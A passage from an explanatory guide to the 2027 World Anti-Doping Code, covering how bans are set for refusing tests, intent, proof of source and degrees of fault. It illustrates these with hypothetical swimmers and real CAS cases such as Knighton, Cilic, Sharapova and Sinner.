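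The 2027 Code partly addresses this problem, although an athlete's violation still stands even when support staff are at fault. According to the World Anti-Doping Agency's guide, support staff must now exercise the highest duty of care in protecting athletes from unintentional violations. Sports bodies must also adopt conduct rules that let them discipline staff who fail in their duties but commit no violation themselves.

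### Why avoiding a test carries four years

When a violation depends on what a laboratory finds, a doped athlete has a reason to avoid giving a sample. Article 10.3.1 therefore starts the ban for evading, refusing or failing to submit to a test at four years, the same as for the presence of a non-specified substance such as testosterone.

WADA does not explain the figure in a comment, but it removes an incentive to refuse tests. If refusing carried only a two-year ban, a swimmer who knew she had testosterone in her body could refuse and shorten her ban by two years. With equal penalties she gains nothing by refusing, and if she gives the sample, the laboratory might miss the drug. She would also lose the backstroke title if she refused, because Article 9 applies to any violation connected with a test at a competition in an individual sport.

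The organisation does not have to prove that an athlete who refused a test was doped. In *F. v. IOC* (2005), officials had asked a Hungarian discus thrower for a urine sample on the night he finished first at the 2004 Athens Olympics. The Court of Arbitration for Sport panel held that he had committed a violation by failing to submit to the test without a compelling justification.

Four years is severe for someone who refuses in a panic or because she believes the testers have broken the rules, and the Code makes some allowance for this. A compelling justification defeats a charge of refusing or failing to submit. If an athlete proves that her failure to submit was unintentional, the ban is two years. In other cases, exceptional circumstances can reduce the ban to between two and four years, depending on her fault. An athlete who doubts the testers' credentials is usually much safer giving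 the sample and contesting it afterwards.

The four-year ban for refusing a test doesn't remove every reason to avoid one. Aggravating circumstances can add up to two years to a ban, and an organisation may struggle to prove them without the sample. Athletes can also avoid testers by being somewhere else. Three missed tests or filing failures within 12 months carry a two-year ban, which a panel can reduce to one year if the athlete was less at fault. An athlete may therefore get a shorter ban by missing tests and appearing disorganised than by refusing one in person.

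WADA has tried to limit this advantage. She cannot get the reduction to one year if her last-minute changes of location or other conduct raise a serious suspicion that she was trying to avoid testing. If the organisation can prove that she deliberately avoided testers, it can charge her with evasion instead. In its comment on these cases, WADA says that missed tests and filing failures are not just "paperwork violations", because they make it harder to catch doped athletes.

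### Which results the athlete loses

The swimmer automatically loses her backstroke title under Article 9, even if she bore No Fault. The panel in Raducan's case considered similar wording in the IOC's rules and looked up "automatic" in a dictionary, which defined it as "following necessarily". The panel acknowledged that automatic loss was severe for a gold medallist but considered it fair to all the other athletes.

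An athlete may also lose results from other competitions at the same event. Suppose the swimmer wins the freestyle on Monday, a rival spikes her drink on Tuesday, and she then wins the butterfly on Wednesday and the backstroke on Thursday, when she gives her positive sample. If she proves that she bore No Fault, she still loses her backstroke win. Under Article 10.1.1, she keeps her freestyle win because the drug could not have affected it, but she may lose her butterfly win if the drug probably helped her.

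If she cannot prove No Fault, the event's organisers can cancel all three results. They may consider how serious the violation was and whether she tested negative after her other races.

Raducan won three medals in Sydney, and 5RB's *Raducan v IOC* notes that the IOC took only the individual gold. She kept the team gold, won the day before she took her first tablet, and a silver in the vault, after which she gave a clean sample. Under the 2027 Code, she would probably have struggled to prove No Fault, because WADA holds athletes responsible for their choice of medical staff. If she had failed, the organisers could have decided whether to disqualify her vault result, and the clean sample would have counted in her favour.

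The IOC could also have suspended Raducan for up to six months, but it gave her no further punishment, and the panel agreed. Baxter served a three-month ban from the international ski federation and contested only how the federation had calculated the dates. His appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport concerned only the Olympic result. The panel thought he was "a sincere and honest man" who had not tried to gain an advantage. It upheld the loss of his medal but did not make him pay the IOC's costs.

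## Setting the starting length of the ban

After a panel finds a presence, use or possession violation, Article 10.2 fixes the starting length of the athlete's ban. That length depends on the type of substance, whether she acted intentionally, whether her reasons for taking it were unrelated to sport, and whether she can show how it got into her body. The panel considers how careful she was only after it has settled these points.

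The same standard ban takes up much more of an athlete's career in some sports than in others, and it costs a professional far more income than an amateur. WADA acknowledges this drawback in a comment on the 2027 Code. Its main reply is that similar cases shouldn't lead to different bans only because the athletes play different sports. It also worries that some sports organisations would use extra flexibility to go easy on dopers.

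### The substance determines who has to prove intent

The swimmer's testosterone is a non-specified substance, so her ban starts at four years. To reduce it to two, she normally has to prove how the testosterone entered her body and that she did not act intentionally. If the laboratory had found a specified substance, such as a stimulant from a cold medicine, her ban would start at two years and rise to four only if the organisation prosecuting her proved that she had acted intentionally.

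The table gives the main branches of Article 10.2 for a first violation.

| Substance | What the parties prove | Starting ban | Can low fault shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-specified | Athlete proves nothing | 4 years | No |
| Non-specified | Athlete proves the source and that her use was unrelated to sport, but cannot disprove intent | 3 years | No |
| Non-specified | Athlete proves the source and disproves intent | 2 years | Yes |
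| Non-specified | Athlete cannot prove the source, but scientific evidence rules out intentional use | 2 years | No |
| Specified | Organisation does not prove intent | 2 years | Yes |
| Specified | Organisation proves intent | 4 years | No |
| Specified | Organisation proves intent, but athlete proves that her use was unrelated to sport | 3 years | No |

The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose one swimmer tests positive for testosterone and another for a stimulant found in cold medicine. Both say they don't know where it came from, and no other evidence turns up. The first is banned for four years and the second for two, although the panel knows equally little about what either intended.

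This difference makes some sense because athletes are more likely to have an innocent reason for taking a specified substance. But that is a judgment about athletes in general, and an athlete with testosterone in her sample may have an innocent explanation that she cannot prove.

Possession cases have similar starting lengths. An athlete caught with a non-specified substance faces a four-year ban, which falls to two years if she proves that the violation was not intentional. For a specified substance, the ban is two years, or four if the anti-doping organisation proves intent.

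### Taking a known risk counts as intentional

Under Article 10.2.6, an athlete acts intentionally if she knew she was breaking the rules, or if she knew there was a significant risk of breaking them and manifestly disregarded it. Lawyers would usually call the second case recklessness.

Suppose three swimmers each take a capsule containing a steroid. The first knows what is in it. The second takes it despite hearing from a teammate that the seller's products often contain steroids. The third buys hers from an ordinary shop and never thinks about doping. The first two acted intentionally, but the third did not, even if a sensible athlete would have made enquiries, because the definition requires actual knowledge of the risk. A panel can still count her carelessness against her when it considers fault.

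The definition does not mention motive, so an athlete can act intentionally without wanting to perform better, for example by knowingly taking a banned drug at a party. WADA also limits the definition to Article 10.2, so it does not define "intentional" in tampering cases.

The broad definition makes the case harder for the swimmer with testosterone in her sample, because she has to persuade the panel that she did not knowingly dope and that she did not knowingly take a serious risk of doping. Both are hard to prove without explaining where the testosterone came from.

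### Use that had nothing to do with sport

The 2027 Code introduces a three-year ban for athletes who cannot disprove intent but whose use was unrelated to sport performance. *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, presents the new tiers for non-specified substances as a response to a long-standing concern about proportionality. For example, an athlete who took a steroid to improve her appearance has still broken the rules, but she wasn't trying to gain an unfair advantage in competition.

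An athlete who used a non-specified substance has to prove both its source and her reason for using it. If the substance is specified, she has to show that the context was unrelated to sport only after the anti-doping organisation has proved intent. In both cases, the panel cannot shorten the three-year ban because of a low degree of fault.

Different rules apply to substances that WADA prohibits only in competition. If an athlete shows that she took a specified substance of this kind out of competition, her ban starts at two years. For a non-specified substance, she gets the same starting point only if she also shows that the context was unrelated to sport. She can then argue for a shorter ban based on her degree of fault.

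Under the 2021 Code's definition of "intentional", panels had to presume that out-of-competition use of a specified substance was not intentional, but the anti-doping organisation could prove otherwise and ask for a four-year ban. The 2027 Code removes the presumption and sets the starting ban at two years if the athlete can show that she took the substance out of competition. The organisation then gains nothing by proving that she took it on purpose.

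### Two-month bans

Some athletes face a much shorter ban, including those who took what the Code calls a substance of abuse, such as cocaine or ecstasy. An athlete who proves that she took it out of competition and for reasons unrelated to sport serves two months.

Under the 2021 Code, the ban was three months, or one month if the athlete completed a treatment programme. Organisations told the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) that one month was too short to process a case and that requiring athletes to complete a programme was impractical. According to WADA's guide, some also thought that treatment was excessive for many first-time violators and made no sense for someone who had accidentally drunk coca tea. WADA now encourages treatment after a first violation but does not require it. A later violation brings a four-month ban, which can fall to two months if the athlete enters an approved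 programme.

If an athlete took one of these drugs in competition but proves that her use was unrelated to sport, the ban is longer, from six months to two years. The panel can consider how much of the drug the laboratory found, how soon before competing she took it, whether it might have helped her, and how much anti-doping education she had received. If she cannot prove that her use was unrelated to sport, the panel uses the ordinary starting lengths for specified or non-specified substances.

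The other two-month ban is for athletes who had a medical reason but no exemption. Suppose the swimmer's doctor had prescribed her testosterone for a medical condition and she had never applied for an exemption. If she cannot get one retroactively, she has committed a violation. She serves two months if she can prove that she met the medical criteria for an exemption when she took it, but she does not have to prove the usual criterion that she had no reasonable permitted alternative.

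WADA's *2027 Code & IS Update Process*, the drafters' summary of the first draft, describes several ways they considered handling these cases. An ordinary assessment of fault worked badly because an athlete whose treatment was legitimate could seem highly at fault simply for failing to apply. The drafters suggested a range of three to six months or a fixed three months. They worried that imposing no ban would in effect grant a late exemption and give athletes less reason to apply in advance. WADA's medical-exemption group eventually recommended two months, according to the second-draft edition of that summary.

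If an athlete who received one of these two-month bans later commits an ordinary doping violation, the panel does not count the earlier case as a first offence.

### Why proof of source usually decides the case

WADA tells panels to settle intent before they consider whether an athlete's fault was low enough to shorten the ban. With one narrow exception, an athlete who wants to disprove intent must first show how the substance entered her system and that the timing fits her sample results.

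The 2021 Code was less explicit about whether an athlete had to prove the source of the substance to disprove intent. In a comment, WADA accepted that an athlete could theoretically succeed without showing the source, but called this "highly unlikely" in a case based on a positive sample. The 2027 Code puts the requirement to prove the source in the article itself and gives the exception its own rules.

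Proof of source can also lead to a shorter ban. An athlete whose substance is non-specified needs it to get the three-year ban. She also needs it to establish No Fault or No Significant Fault, unless she is a recreational athlete or a Protected Person, a category that includes some young athletes. Even if the swimmer is certain that she did nothing wrong, she cannot ask the panel to consider how careful she was unless she proves the source.

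This is reasonable because a panel cannot assess an athlete's precautions without knowing where the steroid came from. If a rival put it in her water bottle, she may be blameless. If it came from pills she bought online after a warning, she may have acted intentionally. The same laboratory report may be consistent with both accounts.

In its guide, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) accepts that contamination is a legitimate problem for innocent athletes, but adds that many dopers use it as an excuse. It complains of "inconsistent or problematic results", mainly from first-instance panels but sometimes from the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). A plausible story is easy to invent, so panels want evidence they can check against the laboratory's figures.

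An athlete who blames a supplement might produce the tub, an analysis of what is left in it, and the doping control form on which she declared it. WADA says that such a declaration would be significant evidence that she had used the product. Contaminated meat is harder to prove because there is usually none left to test. She may be able to prove that she ate in a particular restaurant, but she then has to rely on what scientists know about similar meat, and on whether a normal portion could have produced the amount in her urine.

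#### Tara Moore

Tara Moore, a British tennis player, gave a sample at a tournament in Bogotá in April 2022 that contained two anabolic steroids, boldenone and nandrolone. She blamed beef or pork she had eaten in Colombia. In December 2023, an independent tribunal found that she bore No Fault, so she received no ban, according to the International Tennis Integrity Agency (ITIA), which brought the case.

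The agency appealed to CAS, focusing on nandrolone. A majority of the panel ruled in its favour (Associated Press, *British tennis player Tara Moore is banned for 4 years*, 2025). According to *Doping in tennis*, a summary by the law firm Fox Mandal, Moore had not shown that the concentration of nandrolone in her sample was consistent with eating contaminated meat. She also had not established that the violation was unintentional. CAS (2025) banned her for four years from 15 July 2025, with credit for time already served under provisional suspension.

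Moore's case shows why a general explanation may not be enough. Contaminated meat can cause positive tests, and the first tribunal had accepted that it caused hers. She still had to connect the meat to the amount of nandrolone the laboratory found.

#### Erriyon Knighton

The American sprinter Erriyon Knighton tested positive for a metabolite of trenbolone, another anabolic steroid, in March 2024. A US tribunal accepted that the trenbolone came from contaminated oxtail and found that he bore No Fault. The US Anti-Doping Agency did not appeal, but World Athletics and WADA did, according to WADA's account after the final ruling.

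At a CAS hearing in June 2025, World Athletics and WADA argued that Knighton's explanation was statistically impossible. According to CAS, the panel found no proof that oxtail imported into the United States was likely to contain enough trenbolone to cause his result. In September 2025 it banned him for four years, which would keep him out of the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics, according to the Associated Press' *US sprinter Knighton banned for four years* (2025).

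WADA said its witnesses included experts who had testified for the US agency at the first hearing. Knighton's agent complained that the sprinter was being punished for choosing the wrong restaurant, according to SuperSport's *Banned US sprinter Knighton punished for choosing wrong restaurant says agent*. The complaint would be fair if the oxtail had caused the positive test, but the panel did not accept that it had.

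Moore and Knighton both went from no ban to a four-year ban because two panels disagreed about where the steroids came from. CAS did not have to find that either athlete had deliberately taken a steroid. The athletes had the burden of proof, and once their explanation about meat failed, they had little else to support a shorter ban.

Knighton's case also shows that the outcome can depend on who can appeal. If the US agency had been the only body able to challenge the first decision, he would have served no ban.

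### The "narrowest of corridors"

The 2027 Code gives athletes who cannot find the source one limited way to avoid a four-year ban. Under Article 10.2.1.3, a panel may reduce the ban to two years if reliable scientific evidence establishes that the violation was not compatible with intentional use of a prohibited substance. WADA calls this route the "narrowest of corridors", a phrase it takes from earlier cases.

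An athlete relying on the new exception has to prove this to the panel's comfortable satisfaction, the same standard the organisation must meet to prove a violation. That is higher than the standard athletes normally have to meet under the Code, which is to show that something is more likely than not.

A low concentration does not by itself show that an athlete took only a small amount of a drug. The amount in urine falls as the body clears the drug, so a trace could come from something she ate that morning or from a full dose she took some time before. She has to give the panel a scientific reason to rule out the larger dose.

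WADA gives two examples of evidence that could do this. One is an amount too small to have a therapeutic effect, together with a metabolic profile showing that the drug entered her body very recently. If her body has had little time to clear the drug, a small amount suggests a small dose. The other is an earlier or later sample confirming that the drug found was not left over from a doping course. A negative test a few days before the positive one might help, depending on how long the drug normally stays detectable.

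Luck partly determines whether an athlete has a useful second sample. By the time she hears about the positive result, the drug may have left her body, so scientists may learn very little from a new sample. An athlete whom testers visit every few weeks is therefore more likely to have a useful second sample than one they visit once a year, even if both are innocent.

WADA also lists evidence that is not enough to get an athlete the reduction: years of negative tests, unchanged body weight or race times, the lack of any reason to dope, and testimony from her and her supporters. WADA thinks hair tests are unlikely to be reliable for disproving intentional doping, and Bird & Bird note that the 2027 Code treats lie-detector results as unreliable too. The denials and lie-detector tests that the swimmer Jessica Foschi offered would not meet the new requirement without scientific evidence.

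The panel may consider other evidence, as long as the athlete also presents scientific evidence. She does not have to prove separately that her case is "exceptional". WADA says the word describes how rarely athletes will meet the other requirements.

If she succeeds, she serves two years and cannot ask for less on the basis of fault, because proving that she did not dope intentionally does not establish whether she was blameless or very careless. A chart at the back of the Code shows this ban as open to elimination or further reduction, but Article 10.2.1.3 rules this out, and the article prevails over the chart.

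The exception may matter to athletes who lost their cases under the 2021 rules. Knighton should still be serving his ban on 1 January 2027, so he could ask for a reduction under the transitional rules. But he would need scientific evidence that excludes intentional use, and his failed oxtail explanation does not provide it.

### How the starting ban has changed

In the 2003 Code, the ban for a first violation was normally two years. Under the 2021 Code, the ban for testing positive for a steroid started at four years, and the athlete could reduce it to two by disproving intent. After the 2021 edition took effect, people working with it asked whether a reckless athlete should get the same ban as one who had knowingly doped, and whether an athlete could disprove intent without proving where the substance came from.

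In the first draft of the 2027 Code, which WADA put out for consultation in 2024, the answer to both questions was a three-year ban. The final version kept a three-year tier, but for a different purpose.

| Text | Starting ban for a steroid such as testosterone | Reason for the approach |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 Code | Normally two years | A standard ban, with cuts for little or no fault so that it could work in countries whose courts required fault |
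| 2021 Code | Four years, or two if the athlete disproved intent | Longer bans for athletes who acted intentionally |
| First draft of the 2027 Code | Four years; three if the athlete was only reckless, or if science excluded intent without a proven source; two if she proved the source and was neither reckless nor intentional | Questions about recklessness and unknown sources under the 2021 Code |
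| 2027 Code | Four years; three if she proved the source and her use was unrelated to sport; two if she proved the source and disproved intent, or if science excluded intent without a proven source | A more flexible scheme, which WADA considers fairer |

The proposal on recklessness had support. WADA reported that most of those who commented on the first draft welcomed its more flexible approach, although many found the wording complicated. The second draft rewrote the article and restored the 2021 definition of "intentional", which includes disregarding a known risk. In April 2025, WADA also consulted athletes. More than 600 athletes and athlete commissions responded, and a majority favoured shorter bans for reckless conduct, according to WADA's guide.

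The final Code nevertheless treats recklessness as intent. A swimmer who takes an unlabelled pill to recover faster from training, knowing that it might well contain a steroid, faces the same four-year ban as one who follows a planned course of injections. If she had taken the same risk for a reason unrelated to sport and could prove the source of the steroid, she would face three years.

A reasonable case for the rejected version is that most people would blame an athlete who planned her doping more than the swimmer who gambled on a pill, and a longer ban would reflect that. But the longer ban would also have given every athlete who planned her doping a reason to claim she had only been reckless. Panels would have had to distinguish two similar states of mind, often with little evidence beyond the athlete's own account.

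The context of the athlete's use may be somewhat easier to check than how large she thought the risk was. A panel can ask when she took the drug, who gave it to her and what she was training for. She can lie about these things too, but messages, receipts and witnesses are more likely to contradict her about why she took the drug.

The change from three years to two for athletes who rely on science alone is easier to defend, because an athlete who has ruled out intentional use to a high standard should not serve a longer ban than one who has disproved intent in the ordinary way. Under the final text, both start at two years, but only an athlete who has proved the source of the substance can have the ban reduced.

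WADA admits that the greater flexibility has made the scheme more complex. Much of the new complexity concerns what an athlete can prove, which makes early legal and scientific help more valuable. An athlete who can afford supplement tests and a toxicologist has a better chance of getting a shorter ban.

### Five athletes with the same finding

Suppose five swimmers, A to E, give samples at the same championships in 2027. The laboratory finds a similar, low concentration of the same non-specified steroid in each sample. None of the swimmers has a medical exemption or a previous violation. All five have therefore committed the same violation, and each loses her result from the race after which she was tested.

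**Athlete A** says she never knowingly took a steroid. She sends her supplements to a laboratory, which finds no steroid in them, and she cannot think of another source. Her friends and coach speak well of her, but she has no scientific evidence that excludes intentional use, so her ban is 48 months.

A could have cut her four-year ban to 36 months by not contesting it. An athlete who accepts the violation and all the proposed consequences within 20 days of receiving the charge gets a 25% reduction, a rule WADA illustrates with a four-year steroid ban. Because of strict liability, A could honestly have admitted the violation while still believing she was innocent. But she would have had little time to look for the source of the substance before accepting the ban, and she could not have asked for any further reduction.

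**Athlete B** cannot find the source either, but she tested negative shortly before the championships, and the metabolic profile of her positive sample shows that the steroid had only just entered her body. Her experts persuade the panel, to its comfortable satisfaction, that these results are incompatible with intentional use. Her ban is 24 months, and the panel cannot reduce it further for low fault, even if it suspects she was not careless.

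**Athlete C** used a hormone gel for a low sex drive, even though the friend who gave it to her had warned that it might contain a banned steroid. Messages between them confirm her account, and an analysis of the gel matches her sample. She has proved the source and shown that her use was unrelated to sport, but she cannot disprove intent because she knowingly ignored a significant risk. Her ban is 36 months, and the panel cannot reduce it for low fault.

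C serves a year less than A, although C knowingly took a risk and A may have done nothing wrong. The panel can give C credit for an explanation it has checked, but it cannot reliably tell whether A is innocent or hiding deliberate steroid use.

The difference can also carry over into a later case. For a second violation, the panel normally sets a ban between two limits, depending on the circumstances and the athlete's fault. One limit is the first ban plus the ban that the second violation would earn on its own. The other is twice the ban that the second violation would earn on its own. If the second violation would earn 48 months on its own, A faces 96 months because the two limits are the same. B faces between 72 and 96 months, and C between 84 and 96.

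Athletes D and E can each prove the source and show that they did not act intentionally. Both start at 24 months, and the panel can reduce the ban if their fault was small enough.

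## Grading the athlete's fault

The panel now has to decide how careful athletes D and E were. Depending on the answer, it can leave each ban at two years, shorten it or remove it.

### Risk and care

A panel measures fault by comparing the risk an athlete should have seen with the care she took against it. Drinking a sealed bottle of water from the team's supply carries very little risk, so she needs to take almost no care. Taking a fat-burning powder from an unfamiliar website carries a lot of risk, and reading the label would not be enough. Because the test is what she should have seen, never having thought about the danger does not reduce her fault.

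The panel also considers her experience, her age and any impairment. Under the 2027 Code, these circumstances count only if they help explain why she fell short of the expected standard. A high fever, for example, might explain why she misread a packet. When the panel decides how far to reduce the ban, it has to ignore the prize money she would lose, an approaching Olympics and having only a year or two left in her career, because none of these explains her mistake.

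This can be harsh, since a two-year ban may end the career of a 34-year-old gymnast, while a 19-year-old with the same degree of fault can come back. But the effect of a ban on an athlete is not evidence of how careful she was. Counting lost earnings would also give the highest-earning athletes the best argument for a short ban.

### Utmost caution

An athlete bears No Fault if she did not know or suspect that she had taken the substance, and could not reasonably have known or suspected it even with utmost caution. If she proves this, the panel must remove the ban completely.

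WADA expects this to happen only in exceptional cases, such as when a competitor sabotages an athlete despite all her care. It also describes three athletes who would not qualify. The first took a mislabelled or contaminated vitamin or supplement, despite years of warnings to athletes about contamination. The second received the drug from her own doctor or trainer, who did not tell her. WADA holds her responsible for choosing her medical staff and for telling them that they cannot give her anything prohibited. The third had her food or drink spiked by a spouse, coach or someone else close to her.

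The third example is the hardest to defend, because an athlete can choose a careful doctor but can do little to stop her husband from tampering with her food. WADA answers that she is responsible for the people she trusts with it. The rule also gives a friend or coach less reason to take the blame for an athlete's deliberate doping, since a false confession is easy to make and hard to disprove. The risk of false confessions is a reason to be suspicious of sabotage claims, but it is a weaker reason to keep a ban in place once a panel has accepted that a claim is true.

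All three athletes can still ask for a shorter ban by arguing that their fault was not significant. WADA also qualifies the first example, adding that an athlete may bear No Fault for a contaminated source if no reasonable person would have expected any risk of a violation.

### How far a panel can cut the ban

No Significant Fault means that the athlete's fault, judged in all the circumstances and against the standard of utmost caution, was not significant in relation to the violation. A panel must find this before it can shorten the ban under Article 10.6. If her fault was significant, she serves the full two years.

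How short the ban can get then depends on the kind of case. The panel can choose anything from a reprimand with no ban to two years in three situations:

- The substance is specified, and is not a substance of abuse such as cocaine.
- The substance came from a contaminated source.
- The athlete is a Protected Person or a recreational athlete.

In other cases, the panel can cut the ban by no more than half. An athlete who carelessly used a skin cream whose tube listed a non-specified steroid would therefore serve at least 12 months, even if the panel thought her mistake was minor. If the ban would otherwise be for life, the minimum is eight years.

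A floor like this can determine the length of a ban. Viktor Troicki, a Serbian tennis player, did not give a blood sample when a doping control officer asked for one. In a 2013 statement, the Court of Arbitration for Sport said that the officer should have warned him more clearly about the risks of refusing, and that nothing suggested he was trying to hide a banned substance. The panel found no significant fault and banned him for 12 months, the minimum under tennis's rules at the time.

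The floor also affects athletes who receive more than the minimum. Dimitar Kutrovsky, another tennis player, tested positive after taking a supplement that he did not know contained a specified substance. The panel in his case thought two years was too severe. According to Doping.nl's *CAS 2012/A/2804 Dimitar Kutrovsky v. International Tennis Federation (ITF)*, the panel reasoned that only the athlete with the least significant fault should get 12 months, and that panels had to work upwards from there. Panels that follow this approach must fit every degree of low fault into the second year of the ban.

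### From contaminated products to contaminated sources

The 2021 Code allowed bans of zero to two years for contaminated products, such as a vitamin tablet with an undeclared steroid in it. An athlete whose steroid came from meat, a herbal tea or someone else's skin was outside that rule. She served no ban if she proved No Fault. If she fell just short, as Bird & Bird explain, she served between 12 and 24 months. A small difference in how a panel judged her precautions could therefore mean a year's ban instead of none.

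The 2027 Code closes most of this gap by referring to a contaminated *source*, which it defines as an unforeseeable source of a prohibited substance. WADA lists medicines and supplements with undisclosed ingredients, food and drink the athlete had no reason to suspect, direct contact with another person, and contact with objects that person has touched. In all these cases, the panel can now choose any ban up to two years if the athlete's fault was not significant.

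A medicine or supplement counts as a contaminated source only if the prohibited ingredient is missing from both the label and information "accessible by a reasonable artificial intelligence or comparable search". The 2021 Code had referred to a reasonable internet search. Suppose a swimmer takes a herbal capsule containing a stimulant that is listed on the manufacturer's website but not on the label. If an ordinary question to a chatbot or search engine would have brought up that listing, the capsule is not a contaminated source.

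The wording leaves some problems for panels. An athlete may get different answers from an AI model to the same question, or a confident answer that a product is safe when it isn't. The model's answer in March may also differ from its answer at a hearing in November, after news reports about the product have appeared. An athlete who wants to rely on a search would be wise to save the question, the answer and the date. Since the test in the definition is what a reasonable search could have found, one wrong answer from one chatbot may not be enough to decide the matter in her favour.

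An athlete's source can still count as contaminated if she never searched, provided that a search would have found nothing. But she must separately prove that her fault was not significant. WADA warns that athletes take supplements at their own risk, and says that panels have rarely reduced a ban in supplement cases unless the athlete was very cautious beforehand.

Global Sports Advocates, a law firm that represents athletes, sees a possible drawback to the wider definition. A panel that once had to choose between No Fault and a ban of at least a year might have been inclined to find No Fault. It can now find a little fault and impose a one-month ban, or only a reprimand. WADA's comment that a contaminated source may still qualify for No Fault partly addresses this concern, but it doesn't remove the panel's temptation to compromise on a light sanction.

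A reprimand and a finding of No Fault both let an athlete compete the next day, but an athlete who bore No Fault has a better chance of keeping her other results from the event. Her violation also does not count against her if she commits another one, unlike a violation that led to a reprimand for low fault.

### Marin Cilic's glucose tablets

The Croatian tennis player Marin Cilic normally took a glucose powder. In spring 2013 he was instead using glucose tablets that someone had bought for him at a pharmacy, according to Doping.nl's *ITF 2013 ITF vs Marin Čilić*. The tablets contained nikethamide, a stimulant banned in competition.

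The packet listed the ingredient in French, as "nicéthamide". Cilic thought this was the same as "nikotinamid", a harmless ingredient of his usual powder, according to Sports Illustrated's *Five things to know about ITF's decision to ban Marin Cilic* (2013). He sent a picture of the packet to his trainer, who said the tablets were fine. Cilic did no further research. He took 11 tablets over five days of training in the week before a tournament in Munich, and left the rest in Monte Carlo because he expected the trainer to bring his powder. He lost his opening match on 1 May and tested positive.

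Cilic accepted the violation but told the Anti-Doping Tribunal of the International Tennis Federation (ITF) that he had not meant to improve his performance and that his fault was low. The ITF agreed that nikethamide was a specified substance. The tribunal banned him for nine months. Both sides appealed to CAS, where the ITF asked for a longer ban.

The CAS panel set the ban in two steps. It first considered objective care, the precautions a reasonable athlete would have taken in that situation, and placed the case in a band according to how far the athlete fell short of them. Each band is the part of the available range of sanctions that corresponds to a level of fault. The panel then used the athlete's personal circumstances, such as inexperience, illness or trouble with a foreign language, to decide where in the band the ban should fall.

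The order matters because almost every athlete has some personal excuse. If a panel considered the excuse first, an athlete who had checked nothing but was tired and far from home might get a shorter ban than one who had checked nearly everything. Assessing precautions first lets the panel adjust the ban for personal circumstances without letting them excuse a lack of care.

On the first step, Cilic had checked the ingredients and asked someone he trusted, which is more than many athletes do. But he could have looked up the unfamiliar word on the packet or asked a doctor. A pharmacy product also needs more checking than ordinary food because it has active ingredients. On the second step, his mistake was understandable because the two names look alike and he was reading a foreign language. He had also used the tablets only as a stopgap.

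CAS found Cilic less at fault than the tribunal had and cut his ban to four months, according to The Irish Times' *Cilic has his doping ban reduced further*. The ban ran from 23 September 2013, but the provisional suspension he had served since 26 June counted towards it, so he had only about one month left.

Before the appeal, BBC Sport's *Marin Cilic* asked whether it was right to shorten bans for players who had merely been careless. Stuart Miller, who ran the ITF's anti-doping programme, said he "wouldn't call it leniency". He thought it made sense for sanctions to vary in degree between a player who deliberately takes a steroid and one who breaks the rules inadvertently and with very little fault. His view carries some weight because his organisation was prosecuting these players.

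### Six tennis players

Tennis has produced several well-known cases in which players did not mean to dope. The table compares six of them.

| Player | Substance | Source | Fault found | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Gasquet | Cocaine | Kissing a woman who had taken it | No Fault | None |
| Marin Cilic | Nikethamide, a stimulant | Glucose tablets that named it on the packet | Less than the first tribunal had found | 4 months |
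| Maria Sharapova | Meldonium, a heart drug | A medicine she had taken for years before it was prohibited | No Significant Fault | 15 months |
| Simona Halep | Roxadustat, an anaemia drug | A contaminated supplement | No Significant Fault | 9 months |
| Iga Swiatek | Trimetazidine, a heart drug | Contaminated melatonin tablets | No Significant Fault, at the lowest end | 1 month |
| Jannik Sinner | Clostebol, a steroid | Massages from a physiotherapist who had used a clostebol spray | No Fault, before an appeal by WADA | 3 months, by settlement |

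Gasquet was in Miami for a tournament in March 2009 with a sore shoulder. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *ITF v. Richard Gasquet & WADA v. ITF & Richard Gasquet* (2009) records that he was not due to play before Saturday, and that on Friday evening the tournament doctor looked at a scan and advised him not to play at all. He went to a nightclub that night and tested positive for cocaine the next day. The panel accepted that the drug had probably reached him through a kiss. Not kissing anyone may have been the only precaution that would have helped him.

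Sharapova could have avoided her violation much more easily. WADA added meldonium to the Prohibited List from 1 January 2016, and she tested positive later that month. She had left it to her agent, Max Eisenbud, to check for changes to the list. In *Maria Sharapova v. International Tennis Federation*, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) reduced her ban from 24 months to 15. According to LawInSport's *Was CAS right to reduce Sharapova's doping ban*, both CAS and the first tribunal found that she did not act intentionally. CAS also considered her choice of Eisenbud reasonable. An athlete remains responsible for keeping prohibited substances out of her body, but a panel can find her less at fault if she delegated the checks sensibly.

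The first tribunal banned Halep for four years, partly because of a separate charge based on her blood readings. CAS dismissed that charge, accepted that the roxadustat had come from a supplement, and reduced the ban to nine months.

A good part of the difference between Sharapova's ban and Halep's comes from the ranges their panels had to work with. Meldonium is non-specified, and Sharapova's medicine contained exactly what it was supposed to contain, so she could not use the contaminated-product rule. Her panel could not go below 12 months, and it gave her 15. Halep's panel could have given her no ban at all. The lengths of the bans therefore don't show that Sharapova was nearly twice as much at fault as Halep.

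Swiatek had taken melatonin to help her sleep. The International Tennis Integrity Agency, which handled her case in 2024, gave particular weight to the tablets' status as a regulated medicine in Poland, where she had bought them. An athlete has much less reason to suspect such a product than a muscle-building powder. The agency placed her fault at the lowest end of the range but did not find her blameless, and she accepted a one-month ban.

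Sinner's physiotherapist had cut his own finger, treated it with a spray that contained clostebol, and then massaged Sinner without gloves. An independent tribunal found in August 2024 that Sinner bore No Fault, because he had not known about the spray and could not reasonably have discovered it. WADA appealed, arguing that an athlete is responsible for his own team's carelessness. It settled in February 2025 for a three-month ban.

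WADA's position follows from its example of the athlete whose doctor gives her a drug without telling her. The argument against it is that Sinner's physiotherapist did not give him anything. Sinner could have told his staff never to use products with prohibited ingredients, but he could not realistically have inspected their hands before every massage. His case shows why WADA needed the wider definition of contamination, because under the 2021 rules a CAS panel that thought he was even slightly at fault would have had to ban him for at least a year, while under the 2027 Code it could give him three months without a settlement.

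### Athlete D

Athlete D took magnesium tablets from a well-known manufacturer. The label listed nothing prohibited, and she searched for the product and each ingredient before buying it. She saved the results, asked the team doctor about the tablets, and declared them on her doping control form. After her positive test, a laboratory found the steroid in an unopened tub from the same batch, in an amount that could explain her result.

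The tablets are a contaminated source because neither the label nor a reasonable search would have revealed the steroid. D can therefore receive anything from a reprimand to a 24-month ban. She can't easily show No Fault, because WADA has warned athletes about supplements for years. She had also noticed that another company sold magnesium with every batch tested for prohibited substances, but she chose the cheaper tablets.

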